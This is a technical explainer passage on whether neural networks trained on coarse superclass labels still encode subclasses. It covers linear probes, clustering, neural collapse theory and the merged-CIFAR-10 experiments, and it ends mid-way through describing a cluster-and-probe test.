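# Do networks trained on coarse labels still represent the subclasses inside them?

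## What does it mean for a network to represent a subclass it was never told about?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into categories. It learns the categories from labels people attach to training pictures, and those labels can be much coarser than what the pictures show. In an extreme case, *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and merged the categories in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. A network trained on the merged labels is correct if it answers "airplane or dog" for a picture of either, so nothing in its training rewards it for telling the two apart. It may still represent them differently, or training may erase the difference.

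Most of the foundational experiments on this question date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers. The answer matters in practice because someone who assigns a value to the class "airplane or dog" and later wants to value dogs differently can do so much more easily if the network still separates dogs from airplanes.

The input is the picture as a list of numbers, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. The features are the last list before the output, and ResNet-18, the network in the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, has 512 of them. The head is the final linear layer, which multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result to produce one score per label, five in this case. A superclass is a broad category whose label the network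 trains on, such as "airplane or dog". Airplane and dog are its subclasses, whose separate labels are not used in training. A coarse-trained network is trained only on superclass labels.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who says that this network still "represents" dogs may be making any of four claims:

- The information is present. Some decoder, however elaborate, can recover "dog" from the features.
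- A linear probe can read it. A very simple classifier, fitted on the features with the help of fine labels, tells dogs from airplanes.
- Clustering finds it. The features fall into a dog group and an airplane group without anyone supplying fine labels.
- The network's own output uses it. Altering the part of the activations that separates dogs from airplanes alters the network's answers.

Presence is the weakest of these. It is formally measured by the mutual information between subclass and features, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the subclass. The natural test is to train the most powerful decoder available, but passing it means little, because the raw pixels would pass too. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation has lost no information about the input, an expressive enough decoder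 with enough data can learn any task from it.

The linear probe is a much more demanding test. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a network, computed the activations $h$ at some layer for a set of labelled pictures, and fitted

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and constants and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The network itself does not change. In a fine-label probe the labels are the subclasses, and the result is the accuracy on pictures that the probe did not train on. The restriction to a linear rule has a point beyond simplicity. A probe on the features has the same form as the head, so its accuracy is also an estimate of how well a replacement head would handle the subclasses with the rest of the network left alone.

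Clustering uses fine labels only for scoring. The best-known method, k-means, starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres or leaves it unchanged. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) used the related Ward's method, which starts with each picture as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that adds least to this sum. They clustered the pictures within each superclass separately, then compared the clusters with the subclasses.

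They scored the match in two ways. For purity, one labels every cluster with its most common subclass and counts the share of pictures that this gets right. Say there are 50 airplanes and 50 dogs, and one cluster holds 45 airplanes and 10 dogs while the other holds 5 airplanes and 40 dogs. Purity is 85/100, or 0.85. That sounds better than it is, since clusters that ignored the subclasses would score about 0.5, and purity also creeps up as the number of clusters grows (one cluster per picture gives a perfect 1). Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance. In its usual form,

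$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(U;V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb{E}[I]},$$

where $U$ is the division into subclasses, $V$ the division into clusters, $I$ their mutual information, $H$ the uncertainty in each division by itself, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ the mutual information that random clusters of the same sizes would reach on average. A perfect match gives 1 and chance gives about 0. The clusters in the example score roughly 0.39.

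Tests of whether a network uses subclass information differ because they require intervening on the network and observing its output. This section covers them last, after the problems with interpreting probes.

### Why erasure is a matter of degree

A layer computes its output from its input and from nothing else, so it can lose information about the picture but never add any. If $z$ is the subclass and $h_k$ the activations at layer $k$, then in a network whose layers follow one another in a chain

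$$I(z;h_{k+1})\le I(z;h_k).$$

A simple decoder can extract information more easily from deeper layers, even though this data processing inequality, taken alone, suggests that those layers should be the worst place to look. When Alain and Bengio probed a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, for the thousand ImageNet categories it had trained on, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code, which contains the same information but won't help anyone who needs to know quickly whether there is a lion.

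Late in training, the features of all pictures with the same label tend to draw together towards a single point, a pattern known as neural collapse. Strictly speaking, this erases the difference between subclasses only if they merge exactly. Suppose airplanes and dogs share a label, and along some direction the airplanes end up centred on 0 and the dogs on 0.001, each with a spread of 0.0001. They would look like one dot on any plot that shows all five superclasses, but a linear probe with large weights could still separate them easily. Multiplying everything by a thousand, for example, puts the two centres a full unit apart, with a spread of 0.1 around each.

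In practice, several things limit what a probe can recover. Computer arithmetic has finite precision, the usual penalties on large weights hinder a probe that needs them, and a small difference among hundreds of directions that vary more takes more labelled examples to find. It is therefore more useful to ask how accessible the subclass information is than whether a coarse-trained network still contains it, since it nearly always does. Accessibility depends on the decoder, the number of labelled examples, and the size of the subclass difference relative to everything else that varies in the features.

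### A probe can succeed where clustering fails

For example, a network's features could have only two directions. Along the first, airplanes centre on 0 and dogs on 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second direction could be background brightness or anything else unrelated to the subclass. Both subclasses centre on 0 along it, with a standard deviation of 5.

A linear probe trained on a handful of fine labels places its threshold at 0.5 on the informative direction, five standard deviations from the centre of each subclass. If the subclasses are normally distributed, the probe misclassifies about three pictures in ten million.

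K-means with two clusters tries to minimize the mean squared distance between the pictures and their cluster centres. Before any split, the mean squared distance from the overall centre is the sum of the variances, 25 from the unrelated direction plus 0.26 from the informative one (0.01 within each subclass and 0.25 between them). Splitting by subclass removes only the 0.25, while splitting the unrelated direction down the middle removes about 15.9, a fraction $2/\pi$ of that direction's variance. K-means therefore splits along the unrelated direction, and each cluster is half airplanes and half dogs, with a purity of about 0.5 and an AMI of about 0.

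| How the two clusters divide the pictures | Mean squared distance left, original units | The same, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| By subclass | 25.0 | 1.04 |
| By the unrelated direction | 9.3 | 1.36 |

The last column shows that the failure is easily reversed. When each direction is divided by its overall standard deviation, so that both have variance 1, splitting by subclass becomes the better solution. This rescaling neither adds nor removes information, and an unpenalised linear probe would do equally well before and after it, because the probe's weights can absorb the change. Clustering scores, however, depend on the relative size of the directions, so a low score may mean that the subclasses have merged or only that something else varies more.

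The reverse case, where k-means succeeds and every linear probe fails, cannot happen so long as each subclass gets one cluster. A point $h$ is closer to centre $c_1$ than to $c_2$ exactly when

$$2(c_1-c_2)\cdot h>\|c_1\|^2-\|c_2\|^2,$$

and that is a linear rule. Any division of the pictures that k-means can produce, a linear probe could produce as well. (The guarantee lapses if a subclass may spread over several clusters, or with Ward's method.) Good clusterability is therefore the stronger finding, and a high probe score does not imply it. The gap shows up in real networks too. In a ResNet-50 that Nguyen and Kornblith trained on superclasses of unrelated things, fine-label probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores jumped about between neighbouring layers.

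### What a probe result needs beside it

If a fine-label probe on a coarse-trained network gets 80% right, that number means little without something to compare it to. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, covers the comparisons researchers have proposed, four of which matter for subclasses.

One baseline is a linear classifier trained on the 3,072 raw pixel values. If it reaches the same 80% accuracy as a linear probe on the network's features, the network has made the subclasses no easier to separate linearly.

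Another comparison is with a probe on the same network before training. Random layers are good at spreading data out. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% further in. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares trained and untrained copies of a network that generates candidate drug molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy, and no property's score differed by more than 0.036. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained copy could generate good molecules, but the probe scores did not reflect this change. The score from one untrained copy may be unusually high or low, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes on a hundred random reinitialisations, which give a range to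 test the trained network against.

The same architecture, trained on the same pictures with fine labels, provides the ceiling. If that network reaches 82%, coarse training has hardly reduced accuracy, but if it reaches 98%, the reduction is considerable.

The remaining comparison uses shuffled labels, and it tests the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these tags from a language model's activations. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have reached most of its score by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

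Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels needs some care with pictures. Words recur between training and test data, so memorising them improves test accuracy, whereas photographs normally do not recur. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler version, which permutes the labels ten times and averages the results. This version also works for pictures, but its accuracy on new pictures should be at chance, and anything higher points to a leak between the training and test sets. Accuracy on the probe's own training pictures is more informative. With 512 features, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 513 pictures, even a random one, so a perfect fit on a few hundred examples is not evidence that the network represents the subclasses.

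Low scores also need caution. A failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point, according to the summary of this literature in *Excess Separability* (2026). The property may still be present in another form or at another layer.

### Readable does not mean used

Even a well-controlled probe result doesn't show whether the network uses the subclass. The head computes five scores from 512 features, so the scores depend on at most five directions in feature space. The features can vary along at least 507 other directions without changing any score. If dogs and airplanes differ only along one of those, a probe can separate them perfectly even though the difference has no effect on the output. A new head fitted later could use that difference, but a probe score alone doesn't explain how the network currently reaches its answers.

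Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested something close to the coarse-label case in language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A small nonlinear probe still recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. In a further test on the full training data, replacing those vectors with random ones cut probe accuracy for the same type of network from 82.5% to 61.4%. This drop is a good argument for the raw-input comparison, although tense was still readable above chance in networks that started from random vectors.

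To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to remove it and see what gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no probe beat the trivial guess. Probes could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, yet removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing coarse part of speech cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it by less than five points. These figures are for words that stayed visible in the input, but the contrast between the two properties was the same when the words were hidden, as in BERT's training.

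More recent work supports the same conclusion. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of components and deleted some of those that a truth probe relied on. Deleting components that the model's true-or-false answer was also sensitive to flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe. The gap was smaller, 10.5% compared with 5.9%, when they averaged over five resamplings of the data.

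A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count shapes. They then copied the activations of single patches from a run on one image into a run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the middle layers, a probe did poorly at reading the count, but copying one patch could change the network's answer from one object to two. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch more than 90% of the time, but copying that patch did not change the answer. The study tested only one model, trained on synthetic images, but that is enough to show that a low probe score doesn't prove the network isn't using a property.

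## Does neural collapse predict that subclasses are erased?

If neural collapse were complete in a coarse-trained network, every training picture labelled "airplane or dog" would have exactly the same features, so a fine-label probe could not tell the airplanes from the dogs. The standard theoretical explanation of neural collapse predicts this, but it relies on assumptions that real networks don't meet. Also, the usual measure of collapse can be close to zero while the subclasses are still far apart.

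### The four parts of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks from three common families on seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits (MNIST) to a subset of ImageNet, and kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this terminal phase, the training error can barely improve, but the loss also depends on how much probability the network gives the correct label, so the loss keeps falling and the features keep changing.

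Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of training picture $i$ with label $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of the features for that label, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training pictures, and $C$ the number of labels. The within-class and between-class covariances are

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top.$$

$\Sigma_W$ describes how pictures scatter around the mean of their own label, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the label means scatter around the overall mean. In a coarse-trained network the labels are superclasses, so any difference between airplanes and dogs is part of $\Sigma_W$.

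Neural collapse consists of four trends:

- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W\to 0$, so the features of same-label pictures converge to their mean.
- NC2, equal spacing: the class means, measured from $\mu_G$, become equally long and form equal angles with one another.
- NC3, self-duality: the head's weights for each label line up with that label's centred mean, up to a common scale.
- NC4, nearest mean: the network picks the label whose mean is closest to the picture's features.

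The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame. With two labels the means sit opposite each other, with three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The angle follows from the fact that the centred means sum to zero. If we scale them to length 1 and let every pair have the same cosine $\kappa$, then

$$0=\Big\|\sum_c v_c\Big\|^2=C+C(C-1)\kappa,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

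For the five merged superclasses of CIFAR-10 this gives a cosine of $-1/4$, or an angle of about 104 degrees.

NC1 is the part of neural collapse that could erase subclasses. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) imagine a network trained to sort ten categories into two superclasses of five. If the network maps every picture to one of two points, no classifier that uses those features can get more than 20% right on the original ten categories, because it can name only one category per point. With two categories per superclass, the limit is 50% for the same reason.

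### The unconstrained features model

A network can classify every picture correctly without neural collapse, so collapse needs an explanation. Most of the theory uses the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) set out in an early form in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model discards every layer below the features and lets the optimiser choose each training picture's feature vector freely. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) justify this in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* by pointing out that modern networks often have enough parameters to produce practically any features for their training pictures.

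All that remains is the head and a list of vectors, one for each picture. With a squared-error loss, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, write the training problem in a form equivalent to

$$\min_{W,\,b,\,h_1,\dots,h_N}\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\|Wh_i+b-y_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^N\|h_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2.$$

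Here $N$ is the number of training pictures, $y_i$ is the label of picture $i$ written as a vector, $W$ and $b$ are the head's weights and constants, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. The argument that follows depends mostly on the penalty on the features, which has strength $\lambda_H$.

Any feature vector splits into two perpendicular parts, $h_i=p_i+q_i$, where the head $W$ maps $q_i$ to zero. The loss depends only on $Wh_i=Wp_i$, so $q_i$ doesn't affect it, but the penalty is proportional to $\|p_i\|^2+\|q_i\|^2$. Every $q_i$ is therefore zero at the optimum, because removing a nonzero $q_i$ lowers the penalty without changing the loss.

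The same penalty also merges pictures along the directions that the head does use. Take $n$ pictures with the same label and replace each one's features with their mean $\bar h$. The loss is convex in the features, which means that its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values, so the replacement can't increase it. The penalty meanwhile falls by an amount proportional to the spread, because

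$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i\|^2=n\|\bar h\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i-\bar h\|^2.$$

For example, if two pictures have one feature each, with values 0.9 and 1.1, the squares add up to 2.02. Changing both values to 1 reduces the sum to 2. Any solution in which pictures with the same label have different features can therefore be improved, so at the optimum their features are identical. Massion and colleagues prove this for any way of writing the labels as vectors. The argument also works for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because it too is convex in the features.

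Zhu, Ding and colleagues add that ordinary training methods can reach the optimum. For cross-entropy with penalties on the head and the features, they prove that the only global minima are simplex equiangular tight frames. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle with a direction in which the loss decreases, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Taken literally, the model predicts that subclasses are completely erased. The formula represents a picture only by its label $y_i$ and a vector that the optimiser can set freely. An airplane and a dog with the same label therefore end up with the same features, and no decoder can tell those training pictures apart.

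The model would predict the same for any set of pictures that share a label, even if the labels were random. Networks do collapse when trained on random labels, and *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes from this that collapse can't indicate whether a network will do well on new pictures. The experiment supports the model as an account of how labels shape features. It is less informative about subclasses, because random labels don't create groups of similar pictures that the network might keep together.

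### A subclass that the standard measure misses

To track NC1, Papyan and colleagues needed a single number that doesn't change when all the features grow or shrink together. They used

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$. The pseudo-inverse acts as an ordinary inverse along directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. NC1 therefore takes the within-class variance along each direction in which the class means differ, divides it by the between-class variance there, adds up the ratios and divides by $C$.

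A small example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a network has two features and two superclasses, whose means lie at $+1$ and $-1$ on the first axis. Each superclass contains two equally common subclasses, whose means lie at $+0.05$ and $-0.05$ on the second axis. Around each subclass mean, the pictures scatter with a standard deviation of 0.01 on both axes. Then

$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}0.01^2&0\\0&0.05^2+0.01^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.0001&0\\0&0.0026\end{pmatrix}.$$

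The pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$ is $\Sigma_B$ itself, so the trace is 0.0001 and NC1 is 0.00005. By this measure the network has collapsed almost perfectly. Yet the subclass means are 0.1 apart, ten times the noise, so a linear probe would make almost no mistakes.

Hui and colleagues use a simpler measure, the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance. This ratio does include the second axis, as the table shows for three sizes of subclass difference.

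| Subclass means on the second axis | NC1 | Total within-class variance over total between-class variance | Distance between subclass means, in noise widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.0027 | 10 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.2502 | 100 |

NC1 is the same in every row. The simpler ratio rises, but its value of 0.0027 in the middle row still looks like collapse unless you know that noise alone would give 0.0002. About 93% of the within-class variance in that row comes from the difference between subclasses.

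Real networks have far more room for this than two axes provide. The centred means of five superclasses span at most four directions, so in a network with 512 features the NC1 measure omits at least 508. Papyan and colleagues had a good reason to define the measure this way, because variation outside the span of the class means has little to do with errors on the training labels. But their formal statement of NC1 is that $\Sigma_W$ itself goes to zero, and a small value of the measure doesn't establish that. Subclasses could survive in the omitted directions, and Yang and colleagues found subclasses in networks that had collapsed by the usual measures.

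### Real networks penalise weights, not features

The two-axis example is not an optimum of the unconstrained features model, because the feature penalty would remove the difference on the second axis. Real training normally has no feature penalty. Papyan and colleagues, for instance, used weight decay, which penalises the network's weights.

In the unconstrained features model, the optimiser can move one dog's features without affecting anything else. A real network uses the same weights for every picture, so changing the weights that separate dogs from airplanes also changes the features of many other pictures. Some of those weights may also help separate dogs from horses, which belong to a different superclass in the merged CIFAR-10, so removing them could increase the loss. Weight decay still tends to shrink weights that don't help reduce the loss, so it may reduce subclass differences,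 but the proof that an ignored difference must vanish no longer applies.

Without any penalty, even the unconstrained features model can preserve such a difference. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, study this case for cross-entropy under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The features, collected in a matrix $H$, change according to

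$$\frac{dH}{dt}=W^\top\big(Y-P(WH)\big),$$

where $Y$ contains the labels and $P(WH)$ the probabilities that the head assigns. Each change is a combination of the rows of $W$, so a component that the head ignores stays exactly as it is for as long as the head ignores it.

The loss in this setting approaches its minimum only as the scores grow without limit, so the class means keep moving apart. In the two-axis example, suppose the superclass means move from $\pm1$ to $\pm10$ while the second axis and the noise stay the same. NC1 falls from 0.00005 to 0.0000005, and the simpler ratio falls from 0.0027 to 0.000027. The subclasses are still ten noise widths apart, so a linear probe could separate them as well as before.

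Garrod and colleagues prove that training in this setting converges to the geometry of neural collapse, and they describe their proof as the first for multi-class cross-entropy under gradient flow. The proof assumes equally large classes, a number of classes that is a power of two, and special starting values built from matrices of $+1$s and $-1$s. Convergence slows exponentially as the scores grow, and from an unfavourable start the features can stay near a saddle point for an arbitrarily long time.

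### Putting the pictures back into the theory

The unconstrained features model also ignores what the pictures look like. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, restore the input by analysing complete networks with two or three layers. In the two-layer case the features are

$$h(x)=\max(W_1^\top x,\,0),$$

with the maximum taken entry by entry, so the only feature vectors available are those that some choice of $W_1$ can produce from the data.

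For two-layer networks, whether the solution with the lowest penalised loss is collapsed depends on the dimension of the data, the number of examples, and the ratio of signal to noise, meaning how far apart the classes are compared with the scatter inside each one. Making the network wider is not enough. For three-layer networks, the solution with the lowest penalised loss is collapsed as long as the first layer is wide enough.

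Hong and Ling don't consider subclasses, but their results suggest different outcomes for two-layer and three-layer networks. A superclass made of airplanes and dogs has a lot of internal scatter, which should make collapse in a two-layer network less likely than it would be with fine labels. But a sufficiently wide three-layer network can map both groups to one point however different they are. Practical image classifiers are much deeper than three layers, so the three-layer result is probably the better guide to what they can do, which makes limited capacity a weak reason to expect subclasses to survive.

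Hong and Ling's proof is weaker evidence than it may seem that networks have a reason to merge subclasses, even when they are able to. Hong and Ling penalise the features rather than the weights because this makes the analysis easier, so they keep the assumption that removes differences the labels ignore in the unconstrained features model. They also assume classes of equal size and leave open whether gradient descent would find the solution they describe.

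Hong and Ling consider regularisation essential to collapse, and cite earlier work in which networks trained without it fitted their data but did not collapse. Garrod and colleagues, however, prove convergence to collapse without regularisation. Those networks might not have collapsed because convergence is slow, as it is in the proof, or because real networks differ from the free vectors that the proof analyses.

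### A limit is not a finished network

Every version of the theory describes an endpoint, either the lowest possible loss or the state that training approaches after unlimited time. But researchers fit probes to networks that stopped training after a finite number of steps, while some variation remained.

Even if $\Sigma_W$ does go to zero, the subclasses may remain separable throughout training. Suppose that in the two-axis example, each further stretch of training halves both the distance between the subclass means and the noise around them, while the superclass means stay fixed. All the within-class variance then tends to zero, as the strict form of NC1 requires. But the subclasses are still ten noise widths apart at every finite time, so rescaling the second axis would make them as easy to separate as at the start.

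Subclasses therefore become harder to tell apart only if the distance between them shrinks faster than the rest of the within-class variation. The unconstrained features model can't be used to predict whether this happens in a real network, because it contains no subclasses and no picture-specific noise.

### Collapse on new pictures

The optimum of the unconstrained features model assigns features to training pictures only. Mixon, Parshall and Pi acknowledge that the model cannot generalise to a test set. This is a serious gap for subclasses, because researchers normally score a fine-label probe on pictures that neither the network nor the probe has trained on.

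Hui and colleagues define two forms of collapse for new pictures. Under strong test collapse, every new picture maps to the point for its correct label. They argue that this is impossible in practice, because a network trained on only ten pictures would then have to be the best possible classifier. Under weak test collapse, every new picture maps to one of the $C$ points, possibly the wrong one.

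They trained networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In many cases the within-class variance became very small on the training images, but it never did on the test images. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the within-class variance fell on the test images, while the final variance on the training images rose. They expect the training variance to reach zero for every training set size if training continues indefinitely.

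Galanti, György and Hutter found in 2021 that collapse does extend to test pictures and even to new classes, according to Yang and colleagues' summary. Hui and colleagues reply that "collapse" should mean that the spread vanishes as training time grows on a training set of fixed size, and that Galanti and colleagues did not show this. But Hui and colleagues also find less spread on test pictures when there is more training data, so the dispute seems to be largely about whether to call a reduction that stops short of zero "collapse".

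The size of the reduction matters more for subclasses than what it is called, and one experiment by Hui and colleagues comes close to testing its effect. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy further on the eight separate categories, using different pictures. Copies with more collapse on their original training pictures reached lower accuracy on the eight categories. They found the same pattern in a smaller network trained first to tell odd digits from even ones and then to distinguish all ten digits.

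This is evidence that collapse makes a network less useful to someone who later needs the subclasses, but it doesn't show that the subclasses had disappeared. Hui and colleagues retrained all the weights, so the result reflects how good a starting point each copy was, rather than what a linear probe could extract from its features. They left out linear-probe results because the accuracy was much lower. Copies saved later would tend to be more collapsed because they had trained longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

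### Collapse is incomplete on hard datasets

Collapse can also be far from complete on the training pictures themselves. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the typical distance between a picture's features and their class mean by the length of that mean. This ratio would be zero under complete collapse. It was about 0.00075 on MNIST and about 0.33 on ImageNet, with the ImageNet figure taken from earlier measurements by Cui and colleagues.

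Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out that in the original measurements by Papyan and colleagues, the normalised within-class variation was around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. A value above 1 means that, averaged over the directions that separate the classes, pictures with the same label vary more than the class means do. The ImageNet networks were therefore far from full collapse when training stopped, though they may still have been moving towards it.

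Zhu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the task, which grows with the number of classes and the complexity of the pictures. Common training practice also contributes. Many people stop training when accuracy on held-out pictures stops improving, well before the long terminal phase that collapse requires. They also randomly crop, flip or distort the training pictures, which adds variation within each class. Papyan and colleagues did neither. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* objects more broadly that direct inspection of feature layers, both in artificial networks and in the part of the visual cortex that handles object recognition, does not support the collapse hypothesis.

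Networks trained on large and varied image collections therefore keep much more variation within each class than the theory suggests, and this variation could include differences between subclasses. The measurements don't show that it does, because pose, lighting and background also vary among pictures with the same label and could account for much of the variation.

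## What is left in the features once coarse labels are fitted perfectly?

Yang and colleagues used the merged CIFAR-10 to test whether the variation that survives training separates subclasses. CIFAR-10 numbers its ten categories from 0 to 9, and they gave the same label to categories whose numbers differ by five. The five superclasses were airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. The original numbering has no meaning, so this is close to pairing categories at random.

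The difference between coarse and fine training comes down to one term in the loss. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for fine labels into the coarse loss plus a term for confusions within each coarse class. For a picture of a dog,

$$-\log P(\text{dog})=-\log P(\text{airplane or dog})-\log P(\text{dog}\mid\text{airplane or dog}),$$

and coarse training leaves out the last term.

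Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with every combination of three initial learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three strengths of weight decay (0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005). Six of the nine networks fitted every training picture. Two with the lowest learning rate got under 0.5% wrong, and the one with the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay never reached a low training error. The main results come from one of the six networks that fitted perfectly, trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005.

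They first checked that this network had collapsed in the usual sense by computing NC1 for the five superclasses and a measure of how far the class means were from the equal spacing of NC2. Both measures changed during training as they had in earlier studies of neural collapse. As in the two-axis example, the subclasses could still differ.

### Distances between the original categories

The next step was to measure the average squared distance between the features of every two original categories $i$ and $j$,

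$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_in_j}\sum_{u=1}^{n_i}\sum_{v=1}^{n_j}\big\|h_u^{(i)}-h_v^{(j)}\big\|^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of pictures in category $i$ and $h_u^{(i)}$ the features of picture $u$. The result is a ten-by-ten matrix, which they drew as a heatmap with small distances dark.

Under pure collapse, airplanes would be as close to dogs as to other airplanes. The heatmap would show equally dark lines along the main diagonal and five places to either side of it, where each class is compared with the one it was merged with. If the features depended on the pictures and not on the coarse labels, only the diagonal would be dark.

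The network ended up in between. In Yang and colleagues' heatmaps from epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the diagonal darkened first and the outer lines followed. By the end, when the training error was zero, all three lines were visible, but the diagonal was clearly darker than the other two.

A little algebra shows why the difference in shade matters. If $m_i$ is the mean of category $i$ and $s_i$ the mean squared distance of its pictures from $m_i$, then $D_{ij}=\|m_i-m_j\|^2+s_i+s_j$ for two different categories and $D_{ii}=2s_i$, so

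$$\|m_i-m_j\|^2=D_{ij}-\tfrac12(D_{ii}+D_{jj}).$$

An outer line lighter than the diagonal therefore means that the centres of the merged categories have not met.

The heatmap doesn't reliably show how well a classifier could separate the categories, because $D$ adds up differences over all 512 features. Suppose two subclasses have a variance of 1 in every direction and their means are 10 apart. Then $D_{ii}$ is 1,024 and $D_{ij}$ is 1,124, a difference of less than 10%, yet a linear probe would make almost no mistakes. The heatmap's three lines could therefore be nearly the same shade even if the subclasses were almost perfectly separable.

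Yang and colleagues also trained for 1,000 epochs, and the fine structure was still there. They claim only that it survives a normal amount of training, which seems right. A thousand epochs is long by practical standards, but it can't show what would happen if training continued indefinitely. Theorists of collapse sometimes train for much longer. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024), for example, includes a run of 10,000 epochs on handwritten digits.

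In a companion experiment, Yang and colleagues made the labels finer than the real categories by randomly splitting each of CIFAR-10's ten categories into two labels. The network therefore had to separate pictures with no systematic difference between them. Early in training, the features clustered by real category. By the end, the two halves of each category were further apart but still relatively close. Both the labels and the pictures shaped the features, whether the labels were coarser or finer than the real categories.

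### Recovering ten categories from five labels

The most striking result comes from a test that Yang and colleagues call Cluster-and-Linear-Probe. It works as follows:

1. Take the features of the training pictures in one superclass and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data that tries to keep close neighbours close.
2. Run k-means on the two-dimensional points with two clusters.
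3. Repeat this for all five superclasses, and treat the ten clusters as ten new labels.
4. Train a linear classifier on the original features, not the t-SNE coordinates, to predict the new labels.
5. Score the classifier on the ordinary ten-category test set. The clusters have no names, so try every way of matching them to the categories and keep the best score.

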